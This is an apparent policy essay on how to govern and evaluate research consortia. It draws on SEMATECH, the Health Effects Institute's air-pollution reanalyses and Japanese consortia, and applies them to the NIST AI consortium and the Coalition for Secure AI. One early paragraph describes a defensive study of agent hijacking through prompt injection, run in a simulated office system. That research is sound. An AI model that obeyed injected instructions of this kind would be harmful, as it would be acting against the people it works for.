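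Some secrecy is clearly justified, such as for weapons instructions and unfixed flaws. Intelligence agencies may know which attacks a foreign government is preparing only through a source they need to protect. Confidentiality also gives testers more access, since a company that expected every failure to be made public might offer only its finished products for testing.

Decisions to withhold results can each be reasonable but together mislead the public. Suppose a centre tests ten models and finds serious weaknesses in three. It publishes the seven good results and withholds the three bad ones until the developers can fix them. From the published results, it then looks as if every model passed. Readers would draw a different conclusion if they knew that three results had been withheld, even without knowing which models were involved.

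Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. To repeat a test, a university team needs the questions, the scoring rules and the model version. With only a final score, the team can't tell whether the model was safe or the attacks were weak. CAISSI built a system that improves its attacks by trial and error, and found that standard security tests often overestimate how well models withstand attackers who adapt.

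The centre has published a method without exposing anyone's secrets. To study agent hijacking, in which an attacker uses prompt injection to take control of an AI agent, CAISSI built a simulated office system with thousands of realistic files. It described its first experiments in January 2025 and released improved code for the test. Any researcher can run that code on a public model to check whether the method works, even if results for unreleased models stay confidential.

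NIST also limits what members of its consortium can say about it, warning that it will "take appropriate action" against those who go beyond its approved wording. This keeps companies from implying that NIST endorses them. But NIST publishes little about the consortium's work, so members are best placed to tell the public whether it is succeeding. A member who thinks the consortium has neglected an important risk would need NIST's permission to say so in a newspaper.

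NIST could make the restriction much narrower by forbidding only claims of endorsement and the release of confidential material. Members could then describe their own work and criticise the programme within those limits.

Classified projects need different protection, since their researchers can't publish freely. The consortium could keep a public register and, before each study begins, add an entry with its general question and expected end date. When the study ends, the consortium would mark the entry "published", "delayed" or "withheld" and give a broad reason. Each year, two or three outside scientists with security clearances could read the withheld reports and publish how often they agreed with the decision to withhold them. The entries would have to be vague enough not to reveal a company's plans, but they would still show if most studies of American models were going unpublished while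 those of Chinese models were published.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute shows how a government and an industry that distrust each other can jointly fund research both will accept. In the late 1970s, American vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed about how much harm exhaust fumes caused, and neither side trusted the other's studies. In 1980 they set up the institute as an independent non-profit and agreed to split its core costs equally. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered fired, so few people could accuse him of giving in to pressure.

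The funders can suggest subjects but do not choose the studies. An independent board oversees two committees of scientists. The research committee plans the programme, picks projects through open competition and supervises them. The review committee has no part in choosing or supervising projects. When a project ends, it examines the final report and writes a critical commentary. The institute publishes the report and the commentary together, whatever the results, and does not recommend policies.

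The second committee addresses a weakness of most grant programmes. Scientists who chose a project and guided it for four years have a stake in its success, even if they have never met the funder. A reviewer who was not involved has less reason to excuse a poor method. The published commentary also shows readers where the experts disagreed, which a decision to accept or reject the report would not.

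The institute's best-known test came after two large studies linked fine particles in the air to early death. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed about 8,000 adults and found death rates 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other differences. An American Cancer Society study of more than 500,000 adults found a 17% difference. When the EPA used this research to justify strict new limits in 1997, industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data. The researchers refused because they had promised participants confidentiality.

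Harvard asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. An expert panel chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team received the confidential records but did not make them public. It first checked the data against original documents and recalculated the published results. It then tried other statistical methods and looked for explanations the original researchers might have missed.

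| | Original difference in death rates | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities Study | 26% | 28% |
| American Cancer Society study | 17% | 18% |

The reanalysis, published in 2000, largely confirmed the studies, but it also found that the link between pollution and death was stronger among people with less education and that sulphur dioxide appeared to matter as well as fine particles. The result was unwelcome to vehicle makers, but they had paid half the core budget of the body that produced it, so critics could not easily dismiss it as the regulator's own science.

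The institute has also corrected research it paid for. In 2002 scientists at Johns Hopkins University discovered that a software setting had distorted their study of daily deaths in 90 American cities. They had estimated that deaths rose by 0.41% for each additional ten micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air. With the setting fixed, the estimate fell to 0.27%, and a different statistical method gave 0.21%. The institute had the new analyses reviewed and published them in 2003, even though regulators had used the original estimate.

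An AI consortium could copy much of this. A developer that won't publish its usage records might let a team chosen by an independent panel examine them under a confidentiality agreement. The team could check whether a safety test predicted failures in use, and a separate committee could review the team's work. Classified test results could go through the same process if the team and the reviewers had security clearances.

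Equal funding might protect an AI consortium's agenda less well. It worked partly because the EPA's job was to reduce pollution while vehicle makers wanted to avoid unnecessary costs, so each had reason to object if the other gained influence. The US government and AI companies now both want to promote American AI. If they each paid half, they might agree on an agenda that neglected inconvenient risks. A third funder that loses money when safety tests are wrong, such as an insurer or a hospital, would have more reason to object.

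Vehicle makers also had a stronger reason to take part. The Clean Air Act made them responsible for showing that their emission controls did not create unreasonable health risks, so they needed evidence that a regulator would believe. No comparable federal duty applies to AI developers in the United States. Scientists also need a developer's permission to study an unreleased model, while anyone studying vehicle pollution can measure city air without asking a carmaker.

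Another difficulty is that the reanalysis took about three years. That was acceptable for fine particles because people would still be breathing them when it ended, but a three-year review of one AI model would mostly concern a product that nobody used any more. The institute's method therefore suits questions that stay relevant for years, such as whether a type of test predicts failures across several generations of models. To review a single release, a consortium would need reviewers who have already agreed to serve and can finish within weeks.

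## Judging whether a consortium works

A review committee can tell whether a study is sound, but a founder also needs to know whether the consortium was worth having. That is harder to judge, because nobody can observe what the members would have done without it. Companies outside the consortium are an imperfect comparison, because members choose to join and may differ from other companies to begin with. Before SEMATECH began, for example, its future members spent a larger share of their sales revenue on research than other chipmakers did.

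Outside conditions also change while a consortium runs. During SEMATECH's early years, the dollar fell, a trade agreement limited Japanese competition, and demand shifted from memory chips to microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, thought these changes might explain most of the American industry's recovery. According to the National Academies, William Spencer, a former head of SEMATECH, also listed exchange rates and trade barriers among the causes.

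It is unclear even whether a successful consortium should raise or lower its members' research spending. If it ends duplicate work, its members can spend less on research and know just as much.

### Asking members and watching share prices

Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan asked SEMATECH's members how much they had gained from a sample of its projects, all finished by April 1993. They used the answers to calculate a private rate of return, which counts only the members' own gains. Flamm and Wang point out that the companies had never consistently tracked these benefits, so the answers are somewhat suspect. When a company would not give a number, Link and his colleagues entered zero, which probably made the calculated return too low.

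Evaluations like this were rare. Link and Finan (1997) argued in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research* that this was because consortium managers and members believed an evaluation would lack rigour and take too much effort.

Members' estimates can be very favourable. Irwin and Klenow cite a 1992 report that Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million through better yields and efficiency, while paying SEMATECH about $17 million a year. Years later, a SEMATECH strategist put members' annual return at 540%, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH’s collaborative model*. But Intel's engineers would have improved yields somewhat without SEMATECH, and a fair estimate has to subtract that improvement.

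John Horrigan used share prices instead. If investors expect news from a consortium to make a company more profitable, the company's shares should rise when the news comes out. Flamm and Wang report that SEMATECH's technical announcements strongly raised the value of members that made both chips and the systems containing them, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. The announcements did little for members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel, possibly because competition made chipmakers pass much of the saving on to chip buyers. Some non-members also appeared to gain. But share prices reflect only what investors expected, and few investors can judge a new manufacturing technique.

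### Did SEMATECH's members spend less?

Irwin and Klenow compared members with other companies, using the accounts of 71 firms from 1970 to 1993. Only 6 of SEMATECH's 14 members were in the sample. The simple averages for research as a share of sales look like this:

| | Before 1988 | 1988–1993 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 10.5% | 11.4% | +0.9 points |
| Non-members | 7.4% | 11.3% | +3.9 points |

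On these figures, members' research fell by three points relative to everyone else's. But part of that gap could come from new, research-heavy companies entering the industry. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each company with its own past, allowing for its age, its research in the previous year and industry-wide changes. This lowered the estimated reduction to between 1.0 and 1.8 points. They applied 1.4 points to members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion and concluded that SEMATECH had cut members' research by about $300 million a year.

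That is about three times what members paid in, which is possible because one shared dollar can replace spending at every member. In Irwin and Klenow's model, if 14 equal members each contribute 1% of their sales and the government doubles the money, each gets access to research costing 28% of its own sales. Total spending, including the 1% in dues, fell by 1.4 points, so a member cut its own research by 2.4 points. Each shared dollar therefore replaced 2.4/28, or about nine cents, of each member's research. Membership saves a member money if each shared dollar replaces more than 1/28, or about four cents, of its own research.

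Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 current and past members about their research spending. Of the five that replied, three said SEMATECH had not changed it and two said SEMATECH had let them spend less. Members' profits as a share of sales rose by five to seven percentage points relative to other companies'. If savings on research were the cause, profits should have risen only about as much as research spending fell, so most of the gain probably came from something else. The estimates for investment and productivity were too imprecise to be useful.

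Flamm and Wang tried to reproduce the study and found serious errors. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results, one measuring research against sales and the other against assets, but this matters little because the two sets are similar. More importantly, Irwin and Klenow published one estimate as a reduction of 1.04 points, but Flamm and Wang got 0.01 from the same data. Flamm and Wang also found that 23 of the 71 companies neither made nor designed integrated circuits.

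Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but the estimates became less stable. For the largest group of general chipmakers, which included all the members, SEMATECH's estimated long-run effect on the share of sales spent on research was an increase of 2.3 percentage points if every company counted equally and a reduction of 8.7 points if companies with more assets counted for more. The second figure implies that members would otherwise have spent nearly twice as much of their sales on research, which is hard to believe. Most of the estimates that gave larger companies more weight were negative, so the evidence leans towards some reduction. Flamm and Wang concluded that the model fitted the industry poorly.

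### What lower spending and continued payments prove

Irwin and Klenow saw the reduction as efficient, because members were getting the same knowledge more cheaply. They argued that this did not justify a subsidy, since companies already want to save money. Flamm and Wang countered that savings make new projects affordable and also raise profits, which may attract new companies that do their own research. The industry could then learn more even though each existing member spent less.

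An evaluator would do better to look at what the research achieved. SEMATECH's 1992 plan aimed to shorten the time between generations of chip technology from three years to two, and the industry did so later that decade. In *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, Flamm (2009) estimated that quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by about 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and 62% a year from 1995 to 1999. A study of research budgets would not show these changes. Flamm also thought that stronger global competition had contributed, so the faster price decline can't be credited to SEMATECH alone.

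The simplest evidence in SEMATECH's favour is that its members kept paying dues after federal funding ended, presumably because they thought membership was worth the money. This does not show whether the public got good value for its share of the cost, or whether the members would have set up something similar without a subsidy. The members also never bore the full cost alone. Texas had funded SEMATECH from early on, according to Issues in Science and Technology, and Flamm reported that the consortium was receiving significant subsidies from Texas and New York by the 2000s.

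The same test works for an AI consortium only if members have to commit money or staff time. Renewing a free membership in the NIST AI Consortium is very weak evidence that a member finds it valuable, while keeping two engineers on a project for another year is much stronger evidence.

### Evidence from 145 Japanese consortia

Studying a single consortium isn't enough to learn which features help consortia succeed. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara studied about 145 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992. Officials at the Japanese patent office matched each consortium's goals to categories of patents. The researchers then counted participants' patents in those categories before, during and after the project, and compared the counts with those of similar companies that did not take part.

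In the simpler comparison, participants already produced roughly 60% more patents than the other companies in the year a consortium started, even after adjusting for their earlier patenting. The joint research can hardly have produced results that quickly, so much of the gap probably reflects which companies took part. A stricter comparison, which removed lasting differences between the companies, found a gain of around 5%. This stricter comparison used American patents, which Japanese companies tended to seek only for their most promising ideas.

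Consortia did better when their members worked on similar technologies. Branstetter and Sakakibara scored this similarity from 0 to 1 by how much companies' patents overlapped. In one estimate, a rise of 0.2 was associated with roughly 14% more American patents. Consortia that did more basic research also had better results, though that finding rests on managers' ratings of only 53 projects. Consortia whose members competed in the same product markets seemed to do worse, but this result weakened in stricter tests.

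Branstetter and Sakakibara found that the size of a consortium's budget made little measurable difference. They suggest that design matters more than money, although they had only rough figures for what each company spent. For AI, their results support basic work on evaluation science among developers with similar models. These developers also sell competing products, which may reduce the benefit.

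Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997) found in *Japanese Research Consortia* that companies that took part in many consortia increased both their research spending and their productivity. SEMATECH's members, by contrast, probably spent less on research, so a rise or fall in members' budgets is a poor test of a consortium's success.

The Japanese data also show why evaluators should check results again after a consortium closes. Participants' lead over other companies shrank as many projects were ending, then grew again. Under the rules at the time, the consortium often owned patents that came directly from joint research, so companies had a reason to wait until it closed before applying. An AI developer might similarly delay reporting a useful method if the consortium's agreement would give it to rivals.

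### An evaluation plan for an AI consortium

Much of the uncertainty about SEMATECH exists because researchers had to reconstruct events from company accounts. An AI consortium can collect better evidence if it plans the evaluation before it starts work.

The outside administrator who asks members which research they would do alone should also ask when they would finish it and whether they would share the results, then keep a sealed copy of the answers for the evaluation. A consortium can achieve additionality without extra spending. Suppose a developer would have built a test by 2029 and kept it private, but instead helps to publish one in 2027. The consortium has brought the test forward by two years and made it available to everyone else, even if the developer's budget has not changed.

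The administrator should ask some non-members the same questions. If non-members complete similar work at the same rate, members might have done their work without the consortium.

**A consortium should choose its outcomes in advance.** A published paper or tool is an output, and even an excellent one can't make AI systems safer until someone uses it. The table separates outputs from outcomes for three kinds of project.

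| Project | Output | Demonstrated use | Evidence that it helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test | The test is public | Developers outside the project run it before releasing models | Models with better scores fail less often in use |
| Security research | The team reports a flaw | The developer repairs it | The attack and close variants still fail six months later |
| Evaluation study | The team publishes a paper | An independent team gets a similar result on new models | A buyer or developer makes a better decision because of it |

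Counting reported flaws can be misleading, because a team that reports 50 trivial flaws will look more productive than one that reports a single way to steal a model's weights. The consortium should therefore have someone outside the team rate each flaw's seriousness before the developer repairs it. It should also publish both the total number of flaws and the share that developers repaired. Adoption figures can mislead too, because developers may prefer an easy test. The number of companies using a test is meaningful only alongside evidence that the test predicts failures.

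**Comparing winners with narrow losers** can measure additionality (how much research happened only because of the grants) as well as a donor's influence on topics. Suppose a fund follows 20 similarly rated proposals on each side of the cut-off. After two years, 18 of the funded teams have finished the research they proposed, and 12 of the rejected teams have done so with money from elsewhere. About 12 of the funded projects would probably have been finished anyway, so the grants were responsible for roughly six.

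That estimate is rough because, with only 20 teams on each side, the real difference in completion rates could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 55 percentage points. The fund would need to combine several rounds to narrow that range. It could also improve the comparison by drawing lots among the borderline proposals. Applicants would agree to answer questions later even if they lost, perhaps for a small fee. The Alignment Project could try a version of this with the 41 shortlisted teams it did not fund, if it still has the panel's scores.

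The comparison works for grants but not for membership, where an evaluator could use delays in admission instead. Because NIST selects from complete letters in the order they arrive, organisations that applied slightly too late to join at the launch were probably similar to those that got in. NIST could ask both groups which tests they have used or developed since the launch. Keener organisations may have applied earlier, so the evaluator should compare only organisations whose letters arrived within a few days of one another.

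The agreement could end the consortium after three years unless an outside evaluator finds that it has met conditions members wrote at the start. For example, the conditions could require that at least three developers outside the project team are using one of the consortium's tests and that independent teams have repeated half its main results. The government never set conditions like these for SEMATECH. Irwin and Klenow mention reports of an implicit agreement that federal money would stop after ten years if the consortium succeeded, but that agreement didn't cover what would happen if it failed.

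The consortium could exempt long-term research from the three-year conditions. It should also set aside money to repeat the measurements two or three years after closing, since some results appear late. For a $10 million programme, an evaluation budget of 3% would be $300,000, which is probably enough for surveys and a few replications but not for a large study of failures in use.

### What the US consortium has published

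The NIST AI Consortium began with broad aims. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, a page last updated in March 2025, lists nine areas in which members would contribute but gives no measures of success. The areas include guidance on red teaming, tools for authenticating digital content, skills for AI workers, and research on how people make sense of AI. Members met in person for the first time in December 2024 to review their work and plan what to do next.

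A consortium can hardly fail to meet an aim like producing guidance on red teaming, because any document on the subject would count, whether or not anyone used it. NIST could make this aim testable by promising that three independent teams would apply the recommended method to the same model and that each would find most of the serious weaknesses the others found.

The six task groups that NIST described in July 2026 have narrower jobs, but most of their goals are still outputs. NIST could count how many developers fill in the documentation templates, then ask buyers whether the completed templates helped them find problems they would otherwise have missed. The group identifying gaps in evaluation science could check after two years whether anyone had started work on the gaps it ranked highest.

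NIST has published useful documents since the consortium began, including draft guidance on how developers can manage the misuse of powerful models and outlines for its zero drafts. But these came from NIST as a whole, which also took public comments, so they do not show what the members added. FedScoop also observed that NIST had released no record of the consortium's goals or accomplishments, which makes the members' contribution even harder to trace.

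The zero drafts may be the easiest of these products to evaluate, because standards bodies keep records. An evaluator could compare NIST's draft with the final standard to see how much of the text survived, then count the organisations that adopted the standard. Finding out whether those organisations had fewer AI failures would take longer and require their incident records.

### The Coalition for Secure AI

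The Coalition for Secure AI has published practical guidance on responding to security incidents, designing secure AI agents, and signing model files. A signature lets someone who downloads a model check that nobody has altered it since the developer released it. These documents address real problems, and companies can use them without joining the coalition. Most describe good practice but do not test how well it works.

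It is also uncertain how much of a consortium's work would have happened without it. Google, for example, has donated material from its existing security framework to the coalition, so only the work of adapting and spreading it is new. That work can still be valuable if smaller companies start using methods they would otherwise not have known about.

No public evaluation appears to compare either body's members with similar organisations outside it. Both may have helped their members in ways that outsiders can't see, such as by introducing engineers who later solved a problem together. But neither can yet show a result like SEMATECH's cost-of-ownership model, which at least eight member companies had adopted within a few years.

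The coalition could begin with model signing, since much of the evidence is public. Each quarter, it could record how many of the 500 most downloaded open models carried a valid signature. It would also have to ask companies how often they check signatures before running a model, because a signature protects only users who check it. The coalition could then send altered copies of models to companies that had agreed to a test and count how many noticed the changes.
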